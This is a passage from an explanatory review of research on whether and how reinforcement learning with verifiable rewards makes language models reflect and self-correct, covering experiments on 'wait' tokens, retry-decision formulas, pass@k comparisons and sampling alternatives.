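The test gives the models more help than the theory requires. Hanna and Corrado supplied correct working that already completed three of the four additions. The result shows that models answer better when they are given good thoughts, but not that they would produce such thoughts themselves. Hanna and Corrado did not then train any of these models with reinforcement learning.

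They did run the training in a much simpler setting, a five-by-five grid. They first trained a small transformer to imitate an agent that wandered between two opposite corners and output "A" when it set off for one and "B" for the other. The letters had no effect on the grid. Then they used reinforcement learning to teach the transformer a new task, visiting the first corner and then the second, with a reward of 1 for success.

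The pretrained agent learned this quickly if it could output the letters and much more slowly if it couldn't. Agents without pretraining learned nothing, whether or not they could output letters. The researchers watched one trained agent output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B", and walk to the second. This is better evidence than the sums, because the agent chose its own thoughts and the experiment compared training with and without them. The pretrained agent that couldn't output letters had found that a few moves in one direction also triggered the pretrained habit of walking to that corner, so pretrained habits can be useful even without a separate channel for thoughts.

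### Why trained models go on thinking

Proposition 4 suggests that thinking should fade with enough training, as it did in the corridor. But R1-Zero's responses grew longer, and the grid agent kept thinking on about 15% of its steps, or roughly two letters per trip.

One reason is that the proof assumes a policy can assign any action to any state. Language models are transformers, which do a fixed amount of computation for each token, and some answers need more than that. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task that lists the links of two separate chains, names a starting point, and asks where its chain ends. They prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer of fixed depth can always answer correctly in one step. Yet a single layer is enough if the model may write down the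 points along the way. For long chains, the network therefore cannot always answer correctly without thinking, so its best available policy is one that thinks.

The same paper proves that rewarding only the final answer can teach a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link. The starting model must already step forwards more often than backwards, and the training problems must include short chains. On a long chain, a weak model nearly always loses its place and is then equally likely to finish at either end, so its score carries almost no information about whether any particular step was good. If trained only on long chains, the model barely changes, even when training time grows exponentially with their length.

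An experiment on a real model fits this. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on the hardest ones. It scored 52.9% after training only on problems that hard, and 96.2% after training on a mixture from easy to hard. It still scored 91.6% when the mixture left out the hardest third of the difficulty levels.

Proposition 4 also requires the discount factor γ to be below 1, but training on verifiable rewards usually has no discount, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 5,000 tokens as after 50. The reward therefore does nothing to remove thinking that doesn't help.

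Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) restored the discount in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with GRPO and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. With γ = 0.999, for example, a correct answer after 200 tokens of reasoning would earn 0.82. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, responses became 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% shorter for Llama 3 8B, with almost no change in accuracy. Phi-4's responses to four sets of harder problems became 33% to 43% shorter, and its accuracy fell slightly on only one set.

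The team had chosen discounts that left accuracy in training intact. In a separate test with a smaller model, stronger discounts shortened the responses further but could also lower accuracy. Some of the text that undiscounted training produces is therefore free padding, but much of the rest contributes to the answer. (These experiments measured length, so they don't show how much of either part was reflection.)

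Another explanation is that reflection helps a model answer questions it hasn't seen. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to prefer reflection, because a policy that has memorized the training answers scores at least as well and needs fewer tokens. Without a discount, making an error and correcting it can at best earn the same reward as making no error. But on a new question with four equally likely answers, a policy that commits to one is right a quarter of the time, while a policy that can try each and recognize failure is always right.

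This explains well why reflection is useful after training, but the argument that training can't favor it is weaker. No model starts out having memorized every training problem, so it also faces questions it can't yet answer during training. The proof that the adaptive policy wins also assumes that the policy receives a reward signal after each attempt. A language model in use receives no such signal, so its reflection is only as good as its judgement of whether an answer is wrong.

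### Answering, then deciding whether to stop

None of this yet explains reflection in the sense of self-correction. The transformer that follows a chain reasons through many steps without reconsidering them, and training makes its backward steps rarer. Self-correction begins when a model has reached an answer that may be wrong.

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a reasoning trace into rounds. In each round the model writes some working and a candidate answer, then either stops or tries again. They split the model's policy into a sampling policy, which produces answers, and a decision policy, which chooses whether to stop or retry. A single network does both jobs, one token at a time, so the split is a tool for analysis and doesn't imply that the model has a separate part for each.

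Three probabilities then determine how often the final answer is right. Let p be the chance that a candidate answer is correct, c the chance that the model accepts a correct one, and w the chance that it rejects a wrong one. Then

accuracy = p c / (1 − [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w]).

The numerator is the chance that a round ends with the model accepting a correct answer. The square brackets contain the chance that the model rejects its answer, whether correct or wrong, and goes on to another round. Dividing by one minus that chance adds up the chance of success over all the rounds.

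A model might get 40% of its first answers right and accept 95% of those right answers. If it never rejects a wrong answer, its accuracy is 0.38 / 0.98, or about 39%. If it rejects half of its wrong answers, its accuracy rises to 0.38 / 0.68, or about 56%, even though its individual answers are no better.

Retrying at random doesn't help. A model that rejects half its answers, whether they are right or wrong, ends up at 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%, the same accuracy as its first answers. Under the formula, retrying improves on the first answer only if c + w is more than 1, meaning the model retries more often after wrong answers than after right ones. A word such as "wait" can therefore raise the score only if its use is correlated with errors.

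In Hanna and Corrado's terms, a retry is a thought action. Stopping on a wrong answer earns a reward of 0, while retrying has some chance of earning 1. If later rewards aren't discounted, the model should retry whenever continuing is more likely to lead to a right answer than stopping with the current one.

The formula treats every round as a fresh draw with the same chance of success, and it puts no limit on the number of rounds. A real model might repeat its mistake, because the mistake is still in the text it is reading, or it might use the failed attempt to do better. (The finding in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that revision on request behaves like generating a new answer gives the simplification some support.)

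### How one score trains both choices

The policy gradient multiplies the terms for answers and for decisions by the same advantage, so when a trace scores above average, training makes both more likely. Zhao and colleagues call this *balanced gradient attribution* (Theorem 3.1). Through it, a reward based only on the final answer can also train the model to check its work.

Their worked example clarifies what "balanced" means. A model asked for 7 × 8 writes 54, decides to retry, writes 56 and stops. Suppose this attempt has an advantage of +0.5. The gradient is +0.099 for retrying after a wrong answer, +0.050 for stopping after a right one, and −0.099 for answering correctly in the first place. The last is negative because the attempt contains both a wrong answer and a right one, and the advantage reinforces both. A single successful correction therefore makes the model more likely to retry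 after an error, but also slightly more likely to make the error again. Over many attempts, those that are right the first time counteract this second effect.

Training on failed attempts can also encourage reflection. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *e3* that when a model stops on a wrong answer, the negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the attempt, including the marker that ends the response. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, some other token becomes more likely at that point, and it may be a word like "Wait".

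One experiment tested this by running GRPO with and without the updates from wrong attempts. On Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, the number of verification attempts and response length leveled off without those updates, and performance fell. Supervised fine-tuning has no equivalent of these updates, since it only makes its examples more likely.

How strongly training discourages stopping also depends on the length limit, because attempts cut off by the limit count as failures. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, it learned to stop early and gained nothing from being allowed more than 8,000 tokens later. This makes it more plausible that the higher limit late in R1-Zero's training contributed to the surge in its use of "wait".

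The same team built a toy model in which the agent keeps guessing until it finds the right action or gives up. The number of guesses rose from 15 to 45, then fell once the agent had learned to pick the right action directly, much as thinking declined in the corridor. They saw no such fall in their language models and suggest that direct routes to a correct answer are much harder for language models to find.

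### The uneven KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues argue that the KL penalty, unlike the reward, affects the two policies unequally. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so an answer with 300 tokens of working contributes 300 terms, while the decision that follows it, which they treat as a single token, contributes one. On this view (Theorem 3.2), the penalty keeps the model close to its old way of producing answers but leaves it fairly free to change how it decides when to stop.

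The contrast is clearest for stopping. Deciding to retry leads to another long answer, whose penalty also counts against the decision. In the 7 × 8 example, with answers of eight tokens, the size of the penalty's gradient was 0.186 for producing answers, 0.079 for retrying and 0.002 for stopping.

There are good reasons to doubt that this matters much in practice. Theorem 3.1 proves only that the multiplier is the same, and the comparison is uneven because a long answer also contributes many more terms to the reward gradient than a decision does. In its own training run, the team gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and applied it as a separate loss, whereas the theorem treats it as part of the reward.

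The uneven penalty also can't be necessary for reflection. *DAPO* dropped the penalty and describes virtually no checking of earlier steps at the start of training, but distinct reflection and backtracking later. It gives examples rather than a count, but they are enough to show that the reward can produce reflection without the penalty.

### The multiplication experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested their account on long multiplication, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one copy with GRPO and fine-tuned two others on written solutions, which included retries and error detection for one copy but not the other. Every training problem was a four-digit number times a five-digit number. The test problems were three-digit numbers times numbers of three to nine digits, with 100 problems for each length of the second number. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

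| Problem size in digits | Original model | SFT without reflection | SFT with reflection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 74 | 75 | 96 | 98 |
| 3 × 4 | 34 | 32 | 92 | 91 |
| 3 × 5 | 5 | 6 | 94 | 92 |
| 3 × 6 | 1 | 2 | 49 | 90 |
| 3 × 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 72 |
| 3 × 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 53 |
| 3 × 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 34 |

Imitating reflective solutions worked as well as reinforcement learning up to five digits. At six digits, reinforcement learning scored 90% and imitation 49%, and at nine digits they scored 34% and 0%.

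The team then estimated p, c and w from the models' outputs. Both models accepted nearly all their right answers. The model trained with reinforcement learning rejected between 40% and 60% of its wrong ones, even on the largest problems. The fine-tuned model had learned to write reflective solutions, but its rejection rate for wrong answers fell towards zero as the problems grew, so it mostly kept its first answer on unfamiliar problems.

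Zhao and colleagues' numbers support a more modest claim than their conclusion that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes mainly from better decisions. At nine digits the fine-tuned model got nothing right, which means hardly any of its first answers were correct, and rejecting more of them would have achieved little. The model trained with reinforcement learning got just under 20% of its first answers right. By the formula, it would have scored up to about 18% without rejecting anything, so as much as half of its 34% came from better first answers.

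The team reports that the formula closely matches the observed accuracy, but this is also weaker support than it seems, because they estimated the three probabilities from the same outputs. They identified retries by phrases such as "Let me recompute", which would miss any correction the model made without such a phrase.

The comparison between training methods is also limited because the amounts of training were unequal. The model trained with reinforcement learning made eight attempts at each problem in each of two passes through the data, while the fine-tuned models went through fixed solutions four times. The theory leaves out clipping, and the only task was multiplication.

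The explanation for why fine-tuning fails is the least secure part of the argument. Zhao and colleagues liken fine-tuning to a KL penalty that pulls the model towards the training examples, and infer by analogy that it must neglect decisions in the same way. An appendix adds a more formal argument that fine-tuning gives extra weight to tokens the model considers unlikely. But fine-tuning could also fail because the model learns from fixed examples instead of its own mistakes, even without any imbalance between answers and decisions. The team also cites experiments by Kang and colleagues in which adding more corrected errors to the examples barely changed how often models corrected themselves, but both explanations fit that finding.

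### When checking is easier than solving

Both theories depend on how the model behaves before training: it must already act better after some thoughts, or its retries must already follow wrong answers more often than right ones. Setlur and colleagues varied this starting point by comparing two tasks for Llama3.2-3B. The model could check a proposed equation in Countdown much more reliably than it could find one, but it had little ability to check its own products when multiplying without tools.

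Reinforcement learning made the model's Countdown responses longer and more accurate as the length limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens. In multiplication, response length went up and down without a clear trend, and accuracy stopped improving at a limit of 2,048. Letting the trained model write sixteen times as much added at most two percentage points to its accuracy.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on a stronger model's multiplication solutions, which included checks of intermediate results, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time the responses grew longer and the extra length improved accuracy, as in Countdown. The fine-tuning may also have taught the model to multiply better, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of checking. But it does show that whether the same reward on the same task lengthens reasoning can depend on what the model could do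 beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues did obtain useful retries in multiplication, using a larger model from a different family. The two results are compatible because the condition applies to a particular model on a particular task. If a model already expresses doubt about wrong products slightly more often than about right ones, the attempts in which it then retries will score above average, and training will make such retries more common.

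## Does reinforcement learning create reflection or strengthen what was already there?

Reinforcement learning can encourage useful retries only if the model already makes some. This doesn't establish how often the model makes them at the start of that training or where it learned to.

Reinforcement learning may create reflection in a model that had little or none. Alternatively, the model may have already learned to reflect from its training text, in which people notice their mistakes and start again, and reinforcement learning may make it do so more often. Researchers have tested these explanations by examining models before reinforcement learning and by comparing the problems that models can solve before and after it.

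### The case for creation

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning creates reflection comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used more reflective words as training went on. Its developers, Guo and colleagues, presented this as a strategy the model had developed by itself. But they also concluded that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock. That gives the base model part of the credit, because any potential that reinforcement learning unlocks must come from pretraining.

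In the largest published test since then, Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a base model with a trillion parameters. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model solved 84.2% of AIME 2026 problems with one attempt each. Its reasoning traces included numbered steps, alternative methods and checks of finished answers, although the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. A sister model with 104 billion parameters wrote structured, self-checking solutions only after the team added a hand-designed reward for them. This difference is the best reason to think that reinforcement learning at a large enough scale produces checking without a reward designed for it.

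The evidence for self-verification consists of example traces. In one, the model works out how much liquid a horizontal tank holds, compares its result with a standard formula, rechecks an integral and confirms the answer. Without a count of such checks in the base model, an example can't show that training created them.

Other examples suggest that the model learned to reflect during pretraining. It writes phrases such as "brain fart", "wing it" and "nailed it" as it works. The reward doesn't depend on these phrases, and Tang and colleagues suspect that they come from internet forums in the pretraining data. Forum users also check their work in public, so the model's self-checking could have the same source.

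Tang and colleagues describe the base model, Ling-2.5-1T, as lacking initial reasoning ability and rarely writing out derivations. But *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, Ling 2.0, describes a 600-billion-token stage of mid-training that added chain-of-thought examples to "pre-activate" reasoning before any reinforcement learning. Ant Group, the developer, presented Ling-2.5-1T as an evolution of the Ling 2.0 series, and the European Open Source AI Index lists its pretraining data as undisclosed. If Ant Group kept that stage, the model had already been trained on many worked solutions, perhaps with checks in them, before reinforcement learning began.

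Longer traces don't settle the question either. Tang and colleagues chose a first-stage objective that favors longer responses, and responses lengthened even on questions the model already got right every time.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues replied most directly to DeepSeek by testing DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. They gave it 500 questions from the MATH training set in R1-Zero's own template, and counted reflective responses using a keyword search combined with a language model's judgement. The base model produced a fair number of them, including an answer about Pascal's triangle in which it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, so reinforcement learning had increased a behavior the base model already had.

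*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) examined whether reflection originates in pretraining. The company's researchers tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2, a family of fully open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint worked solutions that led to wrong answers, added "Wait," after each one, and let the model continue. The researchers had deliberately corrupted some of the solutions, and the rest were the model's own failed attempts.

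In one coding task, a partly trained 32-billion-parameter model had to find an input that would make a function return a given output. At first it repeated the output. After "Wait," was added, it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and gave a correct input.

The models recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of 40 checkpoints and six problem sets, and from an error of their own in 154. They recovered more often as pretraining went on, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computing power used.

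This standard was easy to meet, because one recovery in a set of dozens or even thousands of problems was enough. Every correct answer also counted as at least "implicit" reflection, even if the model had ignored the flawed solution and started afresh. The researchers supplied the "Wait," themselves, so the experiment shows that pretraining gives models some ability to recover from a mistake once something interrupts them, but not that they would decide to interrupt themselves, which reinforcement learning might teach.

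Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked whether a model's starting habits affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. They studied four:

- verification, or checking intermediate results;
- backtracking, or dropping an approach after spotting an error;
- subgoal setting, or splitting a problem into smaller steps;
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result.

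Reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown improved a small Qwen model much more than a Llama model of similar size, and Qwen had shown more of these habits before training. The team then fine-tuned Llama on examples that displayed the habits, and the same reinforcement learning brought it to about Qwen's level. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the benefit came from the habits rather than from correct solutions.

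This is stronger evidence than finding a "wait" in a base model's output, because the team changed the starting habits and saw the outcome change. Setlur and colleagues' multiplication experiment used the same logic. But the priming experiment tested only small models on one game, and it doesn't show whether longer training could have produced the habits without priming.

### Where "wait" comes from

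Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They compared 120 released or final models and counted a model as using the word if the word appeared at least 0.05 times per thousand tokens in its output. The table covers the models whose training history is relevant to the question.

| How developers trained the model | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
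|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL on a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Unknown, because the base is unreleased | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The 18 runs in the first row started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had a median gain of 42.9 points on MATH-500. In the most extreme case, Open-Reasoner-Zero, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the trained model wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

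Gains of this size partly reflect how badly a base model can do with an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% with R1-Zero's template. Some of what reinforcement learning adds is therefore the ability to answer in the expected form, though this doesn't affect the word counts.

OLMo-3 is especially informative because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included reasoning traces and came before reinforcement learning.

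The effect of RL on the rate depended on the training recipe. OLMo-3's own zero-RL run raised it from 5.07 to 12.68, and a similar run on another open model, MiMo-7B, raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps using GRPO with no KL penalty, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. The released recipe had raised it to 1.58 times that value after the same number of steps.

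In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use "wait", on 512 correct solutions with added sentences that opened with the word. The model then wrote it 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word didn't appear once in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had run into the length limit, so training might have removed the word just by shortening them, but it also disappeared when they raised the limit. When they added "Next," instead, training removed 88% of its occurrences. A likely reason is that both words were only sentence openers in correct solutions, and a "wait" that doesn't follow an error doesn't increase the reward.

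### The exception

General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, was the only zero-RL model that acquired the word "wait." The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, more than a hundred times as often, usually to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same recipe on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base left the rate at 0.04 per thousand, below the threshold.

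Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was latent in the smaller base model, citing the Qwen3 developers' description of a pretraining stage rich in science, code and synthetic data. They may be right, but nobody outside the company can check whether that data contained reasoning traces, and one could explain away any exception by calling the word latent.

A second study of the same base model makes the boundary look less sharp. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. "Wait" appeared about 0.3 times per response before training and 5.7 times after. Responses also doubled in length, from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, but the rate per thousand tokens still rose from roughly 0.09 to 0.9. By Kou and colleagues' threshold, the base model already used the word on AIME problems, and training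 made it more frequent. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and tested it on the easier MATH-500, the rate hardly changed, from 0.02 to 0.03.

So three runs from one base model gave a hundredfold increase, a tenfold increase and almost no increase. The runs differed in training problems and test questions, which may have affected the results. The broad pattern in the table still holds, but whether a given run "creates" or "multiplies" the word can depend on the cutoff between the two and on how hard the test is.

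### Whether "wait" follows an error

A model could know a word before reinforcement learning and still learn when to use it from that training. The injected-error test can detect this by comparing solutions with and without a planted arithmetic mistake.

Before zero-RL, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences of the planted error in 47.1% of cases, and at the same point in correct solutions in 19.9%. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Kou and colleagues summarize such pairs with a measure from the psychology of perception,

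d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the word carries no information about errors. For "wait" after training, d′ is 0.63 + 0.66 = 1.29, up from 0.77. The outcome the team had registered in advance counted any revision marker, including "hmm" and "actually", and its d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09.

Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at distinguishing errors from correct steps, but also more likely to write "wait" after a correct step. Before this training, the model already used "wait" and was 2.4 times as likely to write it after an error as after a correct step. Afterwards, it was 2.9 times as likely. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened a weak link that was already there, which fits the theory that retrying helps only when it is linked to errors. This result comes from one training run and covers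 only arithmetic errors. In OLMo-3 models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had much less effect on d′, a measure of how well the model distinguishes errors from correct steps. It rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

All of this concerns words like "wait", but a model can reflect without writing them. Essential AI found that OLMo-2 checkpoints could recover from errors, yet Kou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model rarely writes "wait" and that the models trained from it never do. Tracing where the word comes from is therefore not enough to explain how models come to reflect.

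Direct measurements of the behavior can also be unreliable, because researchers usually ask another language model to label it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of zero-RL on many open models, used GPT-4o to look for three of Gandhi and colleagues' four habits, plus enumeration of cases. Kou and colleagues tested such labels on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. According to one AI judge, the share of sentences that revised something fell from 26.0% to 12.9% over the course of reinforcement learning, but a panel of human experts found that it rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second AI judge agreed with the humans. Sixty sentences are too few to establish the true trend, but they show that the choice of judge can reverse a finding.

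### Solving new problems

The dispute is about results as well as style. If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a base model can already do, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems.

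Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model reliable on the first but stops it from ever solving the second.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 62% | nearly 100% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good with a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when both have many.

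In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Models trained with verifiable rewards usually solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but when given many attempts (pass@k at large k), the base models caught up and sometimes solved more. The team also analyzed the models' reasoning and concluded that current training mainly helps models find solutions they could already produce.

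Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing in 2026 with Qwen3-4B on the 120 AIME problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

The trained model's lead stayed above eight percentage points up to 64 attempts, then disappeared. An 8-billion-parameter model followed the same course.

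*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5%. It could therefore already solve these problems before reinforcement learning, but not reliably.

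Such results are to be expected if GRPO can't learn from problems the model never solves. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that this limit applies to the whole family of algorithms.

When k is large, however, pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the problems the base model solves only at large k may be lucky guesses, which would make it look more capable than it is. Partly for this reason, Yue and colleagues checked reasoning paths as well as answers, but they read only a sample of solutions, which can't remove the effect of lucky guesses from the whole curve.

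### Gains from random rewards and from sampling

Two more results seemed to strengthen the inheritance view. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, including random ones. The models still improved considerably on MATH-500, while models from other families mostly did not.

This is surprising because a random reward doesn't depend on the response, so the policy gradient averages to zero. The team traced the effect to clipping, which treats likely and unlikely tokens differently and so can push a model further towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write code as part of its reasoning, which happens to help with mathematics.

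An improved score therefore doesn't prove that a Qwen model learned anything from the checker. This warning applies widely because much of the research on zero-RL uses Qwen models, though it applies less to R1-Zero, which started from a different base model. The *Reward Modeling* survey adds that test problems may have leaked into training data, which would also inflate the gains.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, first released in 2025, Karan and Du then tried to improve a base model's responses without further training. They sampled from a sharpened version of the model, in which each response's probability is raised to a power α and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If a model gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then α = 4 changes these to 87%, 11% and 2%. There are too many possible responses to list, so their method repeatedly rewrites part of a response and compares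 probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. On MATH-500 they reported results close to those of GRPO. If that held generally, reinforcement learning would be little more than a compute-intensive way to make a model favor its own most likely answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that this didn't hold on harder problems. They set α to 4, as in the original work, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response.

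| Model and test | Base model | Sharpened sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 across three models, but brought no consistent gain on AIME. Even the improvement on AIME 2025 was no better than what the 4-billion-parameter model achieved by always choosing its most likely next token (13.3%). Sharpening also raised the share of responses without a final answer in long solutions from 12.2% to 22.4%. Other settings might do better, but reinforcement learning evidently does something on hard problems that this kind of sharpening doesn't.

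### Longer training and combined skills

The replies to Yue and colleagues mostly argue that the training they studied was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model so that the KL penalty wouldn't limit the trained model's progress. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed on every attempt.

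*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, used an artificial task to control what the model knew beforehand. The model first learned a set of made-up functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for applying one function to the result of another. The model learned a new skill, combining functions reliably, and could apply it to combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones than it had trained on. Supervised training on the same kind of problem didn't have this effect.

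Evidence from 2026 supports both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mostly taught a model to format its answers. When the researchers trained it for another 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient scoring that allowed for formatting errors. At the trillion-parameter scale, Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening". But they describe the discoveries as abilities that had been dormant since pretraining, and they write that reinforcement learning cannot invent mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data.

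A simple calculation shows how these findings can be consistent. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct decisions in a row, and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will find the full solution about once in a million attempts, so a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly record a failure. If training raises the accuracy of each decision to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Training can therefore produce solutions the base model would almost never find by strengthening decisions it could already make.

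Training on that problem alone would achieve nothing, since every attempt would fail. But the model would solve a problem that needs only five of those decisions in about 3% of attempts, often enough for GRPO to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on this point, attributing the limits that Yue and colleagues found to the absence of any signal from the hardest problems and proposing a curriculum to overcome them. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that practice on shorter problems prepared a model for the hardest ones, which supports the idea.

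Whether reinforcement learning "creates" an ability therefore depends partly on whether the ability is a single step or a long chain of steps. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples, so it has little power to create individual steps. But it can make a long chain of steps reliable enough to work for the first time.

### A few decisions per response

Zhang and colleagues measured how many steps have to change. They gave the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B the same partly written solution and compared the next token that each predicted as most likely. The base model wrote the next token unless the two disagreed, in which case the trained model wrote it.

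The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Each of these tokens affects the text that follows, and responses became nearly as long as the trained model's.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, achieving about a third of the full gain. The word probably steers the base model towards a style of working it already had, since the model is unlikely to learn any mathematics from it.

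The later tokens contributed more, another 5.2 percentage points. When the researchers kept "Alright" but used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the later gain therefore depended on the trained model's tokens.

The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning had made the trained model's responses more alike, and mixing in the base model restored some of the variety. The trained model's poor results with many attempts therefore don't mean that its choices are useless on problems it fails to solve. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never have reached.

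In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, few of the borrowed tokens were reflective. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Openings, pause words such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" together made up 2.6%, but some of these came at important moments. In one solution, the mixture added 404 and 405, wrote "Wait" and then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

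Zhang and colleagues tried to produce the same benefit with a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it began a new section straight after a formula. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. A second rule forced the word whenever it was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Under this rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per response on average. The base model could write the word and continue from it, but this didn't help when a fixed rule chose the moment. Venhoff and colleagues had stated a similar conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

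## Does the reflection correct errors?

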